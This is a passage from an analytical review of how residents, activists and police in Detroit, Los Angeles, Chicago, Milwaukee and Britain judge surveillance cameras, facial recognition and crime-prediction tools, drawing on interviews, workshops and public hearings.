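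If people accept cameras mainly because they have nothing else, support should be weaker in neighbourhoods with more choices. Treffers's interviews are a rough check on this idea and only partly fit it. A community leader in what she called "a pretty low crime area" kept pressing the local liquor shop to join. A Black resident of one of the city's more affluent areas said her neighbourhood supported the programme, although people liked cameras "other places, but not here". A lack of alternatives can't fully explain their support. But slow police response was a common complaint across Treffers's interviews, and it isn't confined to poor districts.

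### What the partners got

Some site managers joined for practical reasons. The manager of a block of flats had been paying for private guards, who cost more and achieved little. Another partner said that when his organisation signed up, police took over 14 minutes on average to respond to a call, whereas a mass shooting is usually over in five to seven. A third said that, given two petrol stations at a junction, he would pick the one with the green light because its owner probably cared more about customers.

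They had bought the same package, but their experiences of it varied widely:

| What the city offered | A satisfied partner | A dissatisfied partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | One attempted car break-in in four years, after an incident every few months before | Vandals struck twice in a month |
| Faster response to 911 calls | Police come "almost immediately" | Police come because someone called, with or without the light |
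| Visits by patrols | Officers sign in and ask how things are going | Not one entry in the logbook after two years |
| Live monitoring | Staff in the control room switch to the site's camera as soon as someone dials 911 | Police rang only when an unpaid bill had cut off the camera |

A slight majority of the partners thought the programme had deterred crime, mostly thefts from cars. None could recall the police spotting a crime on camera and warning them. One partner who called the police response "phenomenal" already had some officers' mobile numbers, so that organisation might have got quick service without the programme.

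The programme's most enthusiastic supporter was a woman Treffers calls Maria, who is white and manages a business in one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Drug dealers used her premises to get rid of their drugs during police raids. She joined when local foundation money became available for the installation, and she says the dealers immediately stopped crossing the line of the alley. She had no idea who could be watching so many cameras, but said of the dealers, "that's not what these guys think about".

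Maria also believed that locking people up does nothing about the poverty behind the violence, but she did not see cameras as part of that approach. She thought they had solved a problem that the police had not, and her staff still didn't think of calling 911 because they expected nobody to come. Her story is good evidence that the light can work as a bluff, but it doesn't show how long the bluff lasts or whether the dealers simply moved down the street. Treffers wondered whether Maria's customers, most of them presumably Black, shared her view. Maria said that none had objected.

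### Where neighbours part company

The doubters Treffers met had reasons other than the one Mayor Duggan gave in 2018. Duggan said that resistance to the programme among business owners came almost entirely from those who seemed to have a relationship with the people "up to no good in their parking ...", which may have been true of a few.

One Black business owner wrote to him that the previous light had come down before the business opened, because it was "offensive to our patrons". In a largely Latino area near the bridge to Canada, a partner called the programme a "mixed blessing". Fewer catalytic converters had gone missing, but almost every family there had someone who was undocumented or had another reason to avoid being filmed, and people already lived with border patrol and immigration officers. A white association leader who had persuaded a shop owner to join now thought the programme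 was a façade. The police had failed to come when the shop owner had trouble, so he cut the connection and left the light flashing.

Supporters also had doubts. One woman thought the light should be compulsory for petrol stations, but she would not use a Green Light station after dark and drove to the suburbs for petrol. Another, a Black community leader who had encouraged every petrol station in her area to sign up, could not support facial recognition because she had heard that it distorts the faces of African Americans.

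Trust in the police divided people more clearly than race did. A woman who supported both the cameras and the face searches explained, "I'm very trusting of the police". The strongest supporters generally had good relations with their neighbourhood officers, and many did voluntary work on local safety. This matches the pattern in the British surveys, but neither source establishes whether people trusted the police before they supported the technology.

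Opinions also changed with events. A community development corporation used to recommend the programme to building owners whenever residents demanded action on crime. In the summer of 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, residents told the organisation that the cameras were police surveillance and had to be removed, and it stopped recommending the programme. Its representative saw little to gain from promoting it, though he hadn't concluded that it had failed.

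Consulting residents can be difficult. A man Treffers calls Steven, who was planning security for a shopping street, asked on social media what public safety should look like. The replies came mainly from a few white newcomers, and he was still looking for a way to hear from the people who had lived there longest.

### Too little policing as well as too much

Many residents complain that the police don't turn up, whereas critics of surveillance usually complain that the police watch Black neighbourhoods too closely. A community worker Treffers calls Brenda, whose organisation serves one of the city's most deprived areas, said the biggest problem there was not police brutality but "getting police to come out for anything". Worried residents pressed her to put a green light on one of the organisation's buildings, and she did so despite her own doubts. She also had to be careful not to look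 like an ally of the police, because some people told her things they would never tell an officer.

Giovanni Circo, the criminologist who evaluated the programme, described the same mixture to the reporter Sonia Paul in *Why Detroit Might Be the True Test of Whether More Cameras Make Cities Safer* (2020). He said business owners had long been reluctant to call the police because they either distrusted them or expected a long wait, which he blamed on a shortage of officers and the size of the city. A promise of priority response had obvious appeal for owners who expected a long wait. Ahmad Kaid joined around the time of an attempted break-in at his Eastside pharmacy and told BridgeDetroit in 2020 that he had had no problems since.

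The ACLU of Michigan stayed out of the argument for several years out of respect for this demand for protection. Rodd Monts, its campaign outreach coordinator, told BridgeDetroit that the organisation had always opposed mass surveillance, but that many Detroiters felt so unsafe that they were willing to put their rights at risk for cameras. It joined in only when local activists asked for help over the facial recognition policy in 2019.

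The same person may make both complaints. Myrtle Thompson-Curtis, who helps run an urban farm on the lower east side and opposes the cameras, has written that the police arrive late and then often make matters worse.

### The history behind the argument

The average participant in the Eastside fieldwork was about seven in July 1967, when a police raid on an unlicensed bar set off five days of violence that left 43 people dead. The Detroit members of Data for Black Lives, a network of activists, organisers and mathematicians, wrote in 2021 that most residents consider it a rebellion against police brutality. They argued that the events sped up white flight, and that the media then spent decades portraying Detroit as a city of criminals. They wrote that a city "taught to fear itself" can easily mistake surveillance for safety. On this account, 1967 helps explain why people accept cameras as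 well as why they object to them.

In 1971 the Detroit police created a unit called STRESS ("Stop the Robberies, Enjoy Safe Streets"). Plain-clothes officers posed as easy targets and waited to be robbed. They killed at least 20 people, nearly all of them Black, before Coleman Young, the city's first Black mayor, abolished the unit in 1974. Drawing on work by the historian Matthew Lassiter, Treffers traces the Board of Police Commissioners to Young's election and the campaign against STRESS. Residents who went to the board in 2019 to argue about facial recognition were therefore using an institution that came out of an earlier fight over policing. Critics complain that the board usually approves what the police want.

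From 2003 to 2014 the department then operated under consent decrees, court-enforced agreements with the US Justice Department, which had investigated its use of force, its cells and its practice of locking up witnesses. In the *Special Surveillance Issue* (2019) of Riverwise, a Detroit community magazine, the lawyer Eric Williams directly linked this history to the cameras. The police had promised not to scan every face on live video. Williams, the son of a police officer, replied that a department that had spent a decade under a consent decree did not have a good track record.

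Just as this supervision was ending, the state of Michigan appointed an emergency manager, Kevyn Orr, to take over from Detroit's elected officials, and the city filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2013. Orr cut pensions and services but secured about $430 million for public safety, most of it for the police. He also hired Chief Craig and brought in consultants from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, who favoured data-driven policing and strict enforcement against minor disorder. These facts, which come from official plans and court records, explain how a bankrupt city came to have money for police technology, but not what residents thought of it.

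The interviews are more useful for understanding why residents judge the programmes as they do. An elderly Black woman who led a community association told Treffers that "the city went broke" and that people who could not keep up their homes walked away. Older neighbours then formed a radio patrol to stop the area from falling into ruin. Elsewhere, residents watched empty houses to prevent squatting. Between 2005 and 2014, 36 percent of Detroit's properties went into foreclosure. By 2014 the city had 36 citizen patrols, and the police had begun reimbursing patrols for their mileage. The police went to groups like these for help spreading Project Green Light.

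The best-documented link between history and present attitudes therefore connects foreclosure and poor services to a demand for protection. Those who connect the cameras to 1967 and STRESS are mostly activists and scholars. In Treffers's chapters on partners and neighbours, no interviewee mentions STRESS. When Brenda listed reasons for Black residents to distrust the police, she named George Floyd, Breonna Taylor and a then-recent case in Memphis, none of them local. Williams's remark about the consent decree also links history to present attitudes, but it documents that link for only one well-informed lawyer.

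The older events probably matter too, since families pass such stories on, but their effect can't be simple. In the 2022 survey, Black women over 60, who are old enough to remember STRESS, were more reassured by the cameras than younger Black women were. To separate the effects of memory and age, researchers would have to compare long-time residents with people of the same age who arrived later.

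### Seen and watched

Opponents of the programme start from a distinction between being seen and being watched. This distinction came out of research by Our Data Bodies, a project that the Detroit Community Technology Project helps to lead. Its researchers spoke to more than 130 residents of Detroit, Los Angeles and Charlotte about how organisations collect and use information on them. Urban and colleagues report that the residents connected this data collection with losing benefits, housing and job opportunities as well as with policing. One said, "I mean your face is not even your own anymore".

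Being seen, in this sense, means that somebody notices you as a whole person and responds to what you need. A woman who passes four police cameras on the way to the shop while the city ignores her calls about a flooded basement would be watched but not seen. This distinction helps explain how people can resent the cameras and still want more attention from the city. The project studied marginalised adults, so its findings don't represent the three cities as a whole, and Urban and colleagues don't give separate results for Detroit.

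Tawana Petty, who worked on the report, became one of the best-known opponents of facial recognition in Detroit. At a 2019 board meeting she said that her mother was a retired police sergeant and her sister a captain, and that she did not think in terms of "us against them". She objected that a racially biased technology would make a biased justice system worse, and that Black officers would suffer from it too. She later recalled that many of the people angry with the activists at these meetings were elderly. They thought the activists were blocking a system that would keep them safe.

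The activists' alternative is called "Green Chairs, Not Green Lights". Thompson-Curtis traces the idea to Milwaukee in about 1980. Young African Americans there remembered older people watching the children from their porches, and they used green chairs to bring the habit back. In the early 2000s, a group in St. Clair Shores, a Detroit suburb, adapted the idea after white residents were upset at seeing Black teenagers walking to school. The students built chairs and offered them to neighbours who agreed to sit outside at the start and end of the school day. Thompson-Curtis gave out chairs on her own street in July 2019. She wrote in Riverwise that everybody wants to feel "cared for, watched over, and protected".

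The activists want the watching done by neighbours, who know the children's names and can't arrest anybody. But one of Treffers's interviewees pointed out that civic associations in Detroit once existed to keep Black people out, and white residents' groups did much of the watching.

Thompson-Curtis's older brother supports the green lights. He feels safe when he sees one and suggests stopping there. She told Paul that this was a placebo effect, because the police would not necessarily come at once if something happened. Her criticism is fair of the lights as a deterrent to violence, but less fair of the recordings, which do seem to help detectives. She offers no crime figures for the chairs, which could be open to the same criticism.

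The *Riverwise* editors took supporters' fears seriously and wrote that opponents had an obligation to address them. They proposed that late-night businesses give $5,000 each to health clinics and mental health centres instead of paying for cameras. But their colleague Shea Howell accused the programme's advocates of manipulating people's fears. The editors also predicted that, as the programme grew, the police would be unable to watch all the cameras and would rely more on facial recognition. The programme grew, but the police now make far fewer face searches. The activists can fairly claim some credit, because the rules that limited the searches followed their protests.

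### Los Angeles: a technology without a sign

Residents can see a green light on a shop and argue about it with the owner. Crime prediction is much less visible. Someone in Los Angeles could live inside a predicted hotspot, or have a high score under Operation LASER, and notice only that officers stopped them more often. People's opinion of the software may therefore depend even more on what they already think of the police.

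The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, carried out its own research with residents and published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* in 2018. Its members saw prediction software as a continuation of the policing they already knew, so more accurate forecasts would not have resolved their complaint, and they wanted the city to dismantle the programmes. The group was campaigning against the software while it did the research, much as the Detroit activists were, so its findings are better evidence of why opponents object than of how many residents agree with them. No Los Angeles study seems to have looked at people who live in predicted areas and favour the forecasts, as some Eastside residents favoured cameras.

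Sarah Brayne spent more than two years observing and interviewing inside the Los Angeles police. Her account of the LASER points system showed how one stop could lead to another, so a man who complained that the police kept picking on him might have been right even if every officer had followed the formula.

Brayne also found that the police disliked being watched. The department had fitted patrol cars with devices that reported their location, and the officers' union resisted switching them on. Officers worried that managers would use the data to check up on them without understanding the job on the street.

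## Joint studies: officials and residents assessing the same tool

The complaints of Los Angeles officers and residents are hard to compare because officers disliked the devices that tracked their cars, while residents disliked the forecasts that sent those cars to their streets. Researchers can learn more by asking both groups about the same tool. Nobody seems to have done this for Project Green Light, but there are such studies from Chicago, Milwaukee and Britain.

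The studies partly support the expectation that officials ask whether a tool works well, while residents ask whether it should exist and who gets to decide. But some police officers rejected prediction software entirely, and some residents saw good uses for it.

### One finding of bias, six uses

In 2022 researchers at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that forecasts when and where crime will happen in the city. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people about the algorithm and about bias in policing. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers and five had public sector roles, including two police officers. No police force had adopted the algorithm at the time, but it could be compared with a failed programme, Chicago's heat list, which the city had already dropped and whose scores the inspector general found unreliable.

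The algorithm's developers had also looked for bias in how the police respond to crime. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too. In poorer areas, arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers thought the police were short of resources and put wealthier areas first. They proposed sending patrols where the need was greatest.

Ziosi and Pruss sorted what people did with the evidence of bias into six uses:

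| Use | Aim | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reform | Share out policing more fairly | A researcher wanted better policing for areas that are "both over- and under-policed" |
| Reaffirm | Defend policing as it is | An officer said patrols simply go where the crime is |
| Reject | Keep the software out of policing | The head of a group for people leaving prison called it "just racist" |
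| Reveal | Turn the data on the police | Researchers published misconduct records and looked for patterns in residents' complaints |
| Reframe | Treat crime as a result of poverty and segregation | A community worker said nobody can "scare people out of crimes of poverty" |
| Repair | Put resources into neighbourhoods | An organiser asked how the information could help build healthy communities |

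The officer who defended current patrols told Ziosi and Pruss, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." This is a good answer only if police records measure crime fairly, which the feedback-loop argument disputes. Ziosi and Pruss attribute the response to public sector interviewees in general, but every police quotation they give for it comes from this one officer.

The people involved were also probably not all responding to the same evidence. The developers had found that the police did too little in poor areas when crime rose, whereas the officer was responding to the accusation that they did too much. Ziosi and Pruss noticed that "overpoliced" meant well protected when the developers applied it to rich areas, and something closer to harassed when others applied it to poor ones. Only eight of the 18 interviewees had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm.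 The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people use the general idea of a biased algorithm than of what they thought of this particular result.

The same officer said people in Black and Latino neighbourhoods were a "silent majority" who needed the police there. A community worker agreed that many older Black residents ask for more police, but thought they did so because "it's the only tool they know". Neither remark is strong evidence of what residents want, because Ziosi and Pruss recruited residents only through organisations, and four of their seven community interviewees worked for groups that help people after prison. Detroit's 2021 survey is more useful here. Far more residents said extra police would make them feel safer than said less safe, though nobody asked them whether they would have preferred something else.

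Ziosi and Pruss conclude that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction. They openly oppose such tools "in any form" and give most weight to people with first-hand experience of prison or policing, arguing that these people notice injustices others miss. That is a reasonable argument for listening to them carefully, but it doesn't show that other residents of the same neighbourhoods agree with them, and the older residents who want more police are a reason to doubt it.

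### One map, different ideas of what it is for

For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), Haque, Saxena and colleagues recruited 60 people in Milwaukee between May and August 2019: 39 community members, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven police officers. As well as giving their opinions, all of them used a crime-mapping application that the researchers had built from the city's records of robbery, theft and car theft.

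The application used kernel density estimation, a common method of drawing crime maps. It replaces each crime with a small hill, highest at the scene and sloping away on all sides, and then adds the hills together. The height of the map at a place *x* is

(1/*n*) × [*K*<sub>h</sub>(*x* − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *K*<sub>h</sub>(*x* − *x*<sub>n</sub>)]

where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> are the places where the *n* crimes happened, *K* is the shape of the hill, and *h*, the bandwidth, sets its width. Somebody has to choose the bandwidth, and the choice matters. Suppose two robberies happen 600 metres apart. With bell-shaped hills and a bandwidth of 200 metres, the map has two hotspots, one close to each scene. With a bandwidth of 400 metres it has a single hotspot halfway between them, where nobody was robbed. Users of the Milwaukee application could halve or double the default bandwidth.

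Community members and technical participants tried different settings and watched the hotspots change. None of the officers tried other settings, even when the researchers urged them to. One officer with experience of crime maps said the default was fine because such algorithms usually give "satisfactory outcomes".

Haque and colleagues call this anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information seen. They may be right, but the officers also studied the first map for a long time and compared it with junctions they knew. They wanted things the application didn't have, such as police district boundaries and links between types of crime. An officer who needs those has little reason to try another bandwidth. The group was also very small. If a third of all officers would change the settings, a random group of seven would still include none of them about 6 percent of the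 time.

The researchers also found that officers significantly overestimated the number of hotspots. This means only that the officers disagreed with the map, because the researchers compared their estimates with the number the algorithm indicated. For example, an officer might count several bad junctions where the map showed one large hotspot.

In a more revealing task, participants placed five circles on the map, each showing the area one patrol car could cover. Community members and technical participants mostly spread the circles out so that as many neighbourhoods as possible would see some police. Officers put them closer together, so that a car in trouble could get help quickly, and asked for more circles. The residents were planning for deterrence across the city, while the officers were also planning for encounters with dangerous people. Both arrangements are sensible, and a more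 accurate map would not have settled which concern matters more.

In the interviews afterwards, community members questioned why the police wanted such maps. One suspected they would send officers "where they can make the most money", and several mentioned speed traps. The application contained no traffic offences, so this suspicion can't have come from the map. It probably came from what people already thought of the police, as it did for many of the Detroit residents who talked about cameras.

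Yet many of the same community members liked the tool. They thought it could help them choose a house or a school district, and one participant suggested checking car thefts before deciding whether to pay for a garage. Another was willing to share personal data to keep such a map up to date. These community members objected less to crime maps themselves than to the police using them, with nobody checking why.

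The officers also had doubts about the data. One said that when callers report a "suspicious" man and can't say why, he was usually "walking while black". The officer said the police have to send someone anyway, and then the department looks racist. The officer and critics of prediction software agree about what is wrong with the records, though the officer blamed the callers.

Nearly half of the participants were aged 18 to 21, so the study provides little evidence about the older residents who tend to be keener on police technology. Haque and colleagues also describe the interviews with words such as "most" and "several", so although community members clearly raised the question of motive, it is hard to know how much more often they did so than the officers.

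### What people ask for before they agree

Jorgensen and colleagues went a step further and had officials and residents judge tools together. Their one-day workshop in Britain, published in August 2026, brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. The organisers split them into mixed groups, with a fresh set of groups in the afternoon, and asked them to assess 13 uses of AI with racial bias in mind. For each use, a group read a short information sheet and then chose green (low risk), amber (medium risk, for use only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (unacceptable). Some groups ran out of time or left the rating blank. These are the results for seven of the 13 uses:

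| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauging community opinion from public data | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Transcribing or translating victims' statements | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hotspot mapping | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting whether a person will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

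In their summary, Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright. But the groups were unanimous about only one, predicting reoffending, and were split over the other two.

The amber ratings came with demanding conditions. The groups wanted live facial recognition used only for "high-harm crime", not offences such as cannabis use. They asked who was on the watchlist, where the police put the cameras, and whether either choice would fall more heavily on Black people. They also wanted human oversight, published results and community consultation. They objected to using arrests as the main data for hotspot mapping and to treating more arrests as a success, but not to planning where to send resources. They thought the maps might be more useful to health services and other agencies working with the police.

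These ratings don't fit a simple split between police and community, but they are hard to interpret. A group in which the officers wanted green and the residents wanted red might well have settled on amber. The worksheets record only the group's decision, and the organisers did not record the discussions, so nobody can tell how often this happened. Asking everyone for a private rating before and after the discussion would have shown this.

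The order of the uses may also have affected people's judgements. Every group considered live facial recognition straight after the prediction of reoffending, and people who have just condemned one tool may find the next one mild by comparison. The information sheets could have added to the contrast. The sheet on reoffending described the best models' accuracy of almost 70 percent as "not a strong result", while the sheet on live facial recognition included the Metropolitan Police's claim that its system can treat demographic groups equally.

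Recruitment is a larger limitation. Most of the community representatives came through the network of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to improve policing for Black people, and were already working with the police. The officers worked either on racial disparities or on new technology. Both groups were atypical and had some practice in finding common ground.

Some evidence suggests that conditional acceptance was not just a result of this recruitment. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute ran a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas. A market research agency recruited members with a mix of backgrounds and attitudes, and the organisers paid them. Over 60 hours of workshops, they questioned police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners. They also heard about the concerns of separate groups of minority ethnic, LGBTQI+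 and disabled people. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) presents the members' recommendations in their own words.

The members made several of the same demands as the workshop groups. One worried about watchlists because "you could have anything on the list", including people who had been to a climate protest. Members asked for a law before any large-scale use, and for an independent regulator that could punish those who broke it. They had mixed views on crime prevention. Cameras scanning a crowd outside a railway station seemed acceptable, but body-worn cameras did not, because of their effect on Black people and other minorities. Peppin warns that the recommendations are a range of conclusions and not a consensus. The Ada Lovelace Institute had called for a pause in the use of facial recognition before it set up the Council, though outside experts oversaw the design.

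Some of the conditions would be hard to put into practice. One recommendation called for 99 percent accuracy in police uses, and another for 100 percent, which no system can promise. The 99 percent threshold is extremely lax if it means that the software may wrongly flag 1 percent of passers-by. The Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces in the year to September 2025, so that rate would have produced some 30,000 false alerts instead of the actual ten. If the threshold means that 99 percent of alerts must be correct, the force may only just have met it. The members were right to want a threshold, but a lawmaker would have to decide what it measures.

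The ICO found that 63 percent of people were comfortable with police use of facial recognition, but a single poll figure like this does not show what conditions they would attach. Many of them could want every condition on the Council's list.

Later events show that such conditions can matter. In March 2026 Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. At a setting that avoided false alerts for Black passers-by, the system was more likely to miss wanted people who were not Black, so wanted Black people were more likely to be caught. Checking only for false alerts would not have revealed this.

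### When the police object

The four red ratings for predicting reoffending are harder to explain as a compromise, because the organisers had tried to put both police and community representatives in every group. Participants objected to the idea itself. One group wrote that bias was "still baked into this", and another doubted that a score would prevent anybody from reoffending. They suggested asking what would help a particular person stay out of trouble, such as housing or a job. The officers did not defend the tool, though they may have found it easy to give up because courts and prisons are its main users in Britain.

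Some police employees are sceptical even when no residents are present. For *Beyond Use-Cases*, Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people at Police Scotland between July and September 2023: 15 operational officers, nine desk-based officers or officers working with data teams, 11 civilian staff and five leaders. The researchers asked them to imagine how technology might meet, exceed or fail expectations over the next five to ten years. Hardly anyone wanted predictive policing or risk scores. They often wanted much plainer tools, such as a single search that would bring up everything the force knew about a person, or a quick way to send a missing person's picture to bus companies.

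Many of the interviewees' objections resemble those of the critics. Officers feared pressure to follow a computer's suggestion over their own judgement. They wondered who would answer for a wrongful arrest, and one asked "who's gonna get cited to court to explain?" A civilian employee worried that automation would undermine procedural justice, because victims care greatly that someone has given them a fair hearing, even if the accused goes free. Another interviewee remembered an officer in the outer islands who was bad at computers and never kept his logs up to date, but everyone knew him and could approach him, and no system could record why that was valuable.

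A Chicago officer similarly told Ziosi and Pruss that policing is "a social job" and that prediction software could make officers too comfortable behind a desk. He wanted more police on the street, which set him apart from the activists who rejected the same software. One of the algorithm's developers also opposed using it directly to decide where patrols go. A researcher who favoured more police in violent neighbourhoods thought the algorithm was an inefficient way to reach a conclusion anyone could have reached without it.

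Police Scotland's leaders gave a different reason for holding back from facial recognition. One said that "the public are not ready for it", at least in Scotland, and that the force would not use anything that damaged public confidence. This reason depends on public opinion, which can change. *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Scottish government had confirmed it intended to make sure police use was lawful before any deployment, much as the Citizens' Biometrics Council had asked. That October, *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that Chief Constable Jo Farrell was considering the technology for football matches. The workshop groups could usefully be asked whether football disorder counts as "high-harm crime".

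Kearney and colleagues spoke only to people within the police, and staff who work with data were over-represented. Police Scotland could review the results before publication and asked for minor changes, which the researchers say did not alter the findings. The force probably had little influence on the findings, since many of them are unflattering to it.

Jorgensen and colleagues point out that their mixed groups accepted more uses of AI than the Scottish police had. The two studies asked different questions, so this doesn't show that residents made officers more favourable to technology. The Scottish staff talked freely about the future and could ignore facial recognition, while the workshop groups had to judge it and could attach conditions. The workshop had also invited police whose job was to introduce AI.

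### Who gets to decide

Front-line officers complained almost as much as residents did about decisions made without consulting them. A Milwaukee officer told Haque and colleagues, "I never knew the algorithm that was used". The officer used to receive packets of predictions that sometimes contradicted what the team knew about the area. In Scotland an officer described a "mysterious calculator" that determined how many police each area should have. The divisional commander didn't know how it worked either, and the officer suspected that commanders would have fought it if they had known. Another officer complained of bosses meeting without the people who do the job.

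Both residents and police officers may therefore be most likely to question a tool's purpose when someone else imposes it on them. This would explain why Milwaukee residents distrusted a crime map when police had it but liked the idea of having one themselves. It doesn't explain the Chicago officer who defended current patrols. He would have had to follow the algorithm's forecasts, yet he was happy to leave the mathematics to "smarter minds". The stakes are also unequal, because an officer who distrusts a forecast can often ignore it, while residents of the predicted area can't send the patrol away.

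People who agree that residents should have a say can still disagree about what kind. A Chicago interviewee who worked with people leaving prison wanted them to be "an active creator of the system", not just to attend a meeting about it. A colleague from a similar organisation replied, in effect, that a Black developer would do no better than anyone else without training in how biased systems operate. Members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council wanted a panel that included the public to help write the law, with neither business nor government in the lead. They have had some influence since then. In November 2022 the data protection regulator asked for their views on its plans for biometric data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public*, though it could ignore their advice.

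Inviting community representatives to take part may not be enough to draw out their views. At the British workshop, many of the police knew about as little about the technical side of AI as the community representatives did, but they spoke up without much encouragement. Some community representatives held back at first because they felt they lacked expertise, although they knew a great deal about how bias enters the justice system. Jorgensen and colleagues report that everyone seemed confident by the end of the day. In a shorter meeting, the police might have done most of the talking.

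Some people do not take part in these studies. When Ziosi and Pruss asked one Chicago interviewee to suggest further contacts, the interviewee refused, saying that academics kept exploiting the community and never came back. Only 18 of the 62 people they approached gave an interview. Jorgensen and colleagues accept that some of the people most harmed by policing think working with the police is the wrong strategy, and that their workshop did not include these people. They write that any police force or vendor that cited the amber ratings as community support would be misusing their work.

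## Public decisions: hearings, bans, pilots and expansions

Detroit's police ran face searches for nearly two years before the city's oversight board voted on any rules for them. Hearings and votes like this one show who had the power to refuse a technology, what they knew at the time and which arguments changed their minds. They do not reliably show how many residents agree, because people choose whether to attend.

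### Detroit writes the rules late

The police sent the Board of Police Commissioners a first draft policy on 18 January 2019, according to a memorandum by two of the board's staff (Hicks and White, 2019, *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition*). The argument grew after the Center on Privacy & Technology published its report in May. At a June meeting, Tawana Petty told the board that the software would be "the largest experiment on black people in the United States", according to Security Today's *Opposition to Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology Grows in Detroit*. James White, then an assistant chief, agreed with the critics about false matches, calling them "absolutely factual" and saying they concerned him as an African American man. He proposed limiting searches to violent crimes and never arresting anyone on a match alone.

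The board planned to vote on 27 June. Minutes from the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners (2019) record that 37 people had commented at an earlier meeting that month, and that White had offered to accept 15 of the 17 changes the policy subcommittee wanted. Then the chief, James Craig, asked for the draft back. The department told the board the draft needed "technical refinements", but the main change was to drop live video. Craig later said he made the changes in response to the protests.

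Craig also admitted to the board that, had he foreseen the reaction, he would have written a policy and brought it to them before asking the council for money. Bridge Michigan's *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* (2019) reported this along with Craig's account of the first 500 or so searches. About a third had produced a possible match that investigators used, but he knew of no convictions. Willie Burton, a board member whom police had arrested for loudly interrupting a meeting, still objected. He wanted the board to hear from experts and see data before it decided.

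In early September Hicks and White gave the board 26 recommendations. One would have banned any use of the software for immigration enforcement. They also recommended an annual report on whether the software was useful, judging by experience and cost, and on what the city had paid in lawsuits over it. Four months later, police arrested Robert Williams, whose case eventually cost the city $300,000.

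The board approved the revised policy on 19 September by eight votes to three. Lisa Carter, its chair, said the new prohibitions dealt with many of the public's concerns. Craig complained that the debate had been about police abuse and never about "the violent, predatory suspects who shoot and kill people", according to Michigan Public's *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy* (2019). The ACLU and other groups had asked the board to wait for the information it had requested about past searches, but the board voted without it.

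Security Today (2019) reported that the board also voted before letting the public speak that day, which angered opponents in the room. They had spoken at earlier meetings, though Data for Black Lives complained that speakers sometimes got only 30 seconds. The vote is a poor test of Tom Tyler's theory that a fair process helps the losing side accept a decision, because these opponents had reason to think it was unfair.

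The hearings still changed the policy a great deal. The 2019 policy banned the live facial recognition that the earlier rules had allowed and made misuse a firing offence. But views at the hearings were not typical of the city. Supporters were in the minority at the meetings Bridge Michigan described, while Detroiters in the 2022 survey were about evenly divided on face searches.

### The contract and the charter

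Detroit's contract with DataWorks Plus came up for renewal in 2020, during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder. In June a caravan of 40 vehicles drove past the homes of three council members, and the proposed extension came off the council's agenda, according to Biometric Update's *DataWorks face biometrics police contract extension on hold as Detroit residents protest*. The contract expired in July. WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract* reported that the police said they needed to do more "community outreach" before asking for the money again.

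Despite the outreach, about 30 people spoke against the software at the hearing on 29 September, and another caravan had visited a council member's house that morning (Ikonomova, 2020, *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract*). The council already knew about the wrongful arrests of Oliver and Williams when it approved a two-year contract by six votes to three.

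Gabe Leland, who voted yes, described a "delicate balancing act" between giving the police and victims more help and protecting the public, according to Governing. BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension* reports that the police had told the council they had used the software 106 times that year and that it had assisted in 12 arrests. Either side could cite these figures, since the arrests were in serious cases but nearly nine in ten searches had not helped to arrest anybody.

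The campaigners then tried to bypass both the board and the council by working with an elected commission that was rewriting the city charter, Detroit's equivalent of a constitution. They got restrictions on facial recognition into the draft. Data for Black Lives hoped Detroit would become the first predominantly Black city to ban the technology. In August 2021 voters rejected the new charter by about two to one.

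The vote on the proposal was the closest Detroit has come to a referendum on police facial recognition, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about the technology. The same proposal covered water bills, disability, transport and the structure of the police board, and the mayor had warned that the city couldn't afford it. Voters who disliked face searches but feared another bankruptcy had to weigh both concerns in a single vote.

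### A disclosure law and its first court test

Mary Sheffield, one of the three who voted no in 2020, had wanted a disclosure rule since the council first bought the software in 2017. She got one in 2021, when the council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance Ordinance. Explaining its purpose in WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy Detroit City Council approves ordinance to increase transparency*, she said, "Questions must be answered." Before the council can vote on a surveillance tool, the department that wants it must publish a report on how it will use the tool, how long it will keep the data and how it will protect civil liberties.

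The first serious test of the ordinance concerned ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and tells the police where it came from. In 2022 the council approved a $7 million expansion. The ordinance requires the city to post the report at least 14 days before the council discusses a contract, but the city missed that deadline. A group of residents and a local non-profit sued.

They won in part in October 2025, when the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) praised the aim of reducing violent crime but held that the city had not met the ordinance's requirements. The divided panel sent the case back to the lower court, Metro Times reported. The majority added that it was "not at all clear there is any remedy" for the breach, according to BridgeDetroit. The city's chief lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the ruling did not stop the police from using ShotSpotter.

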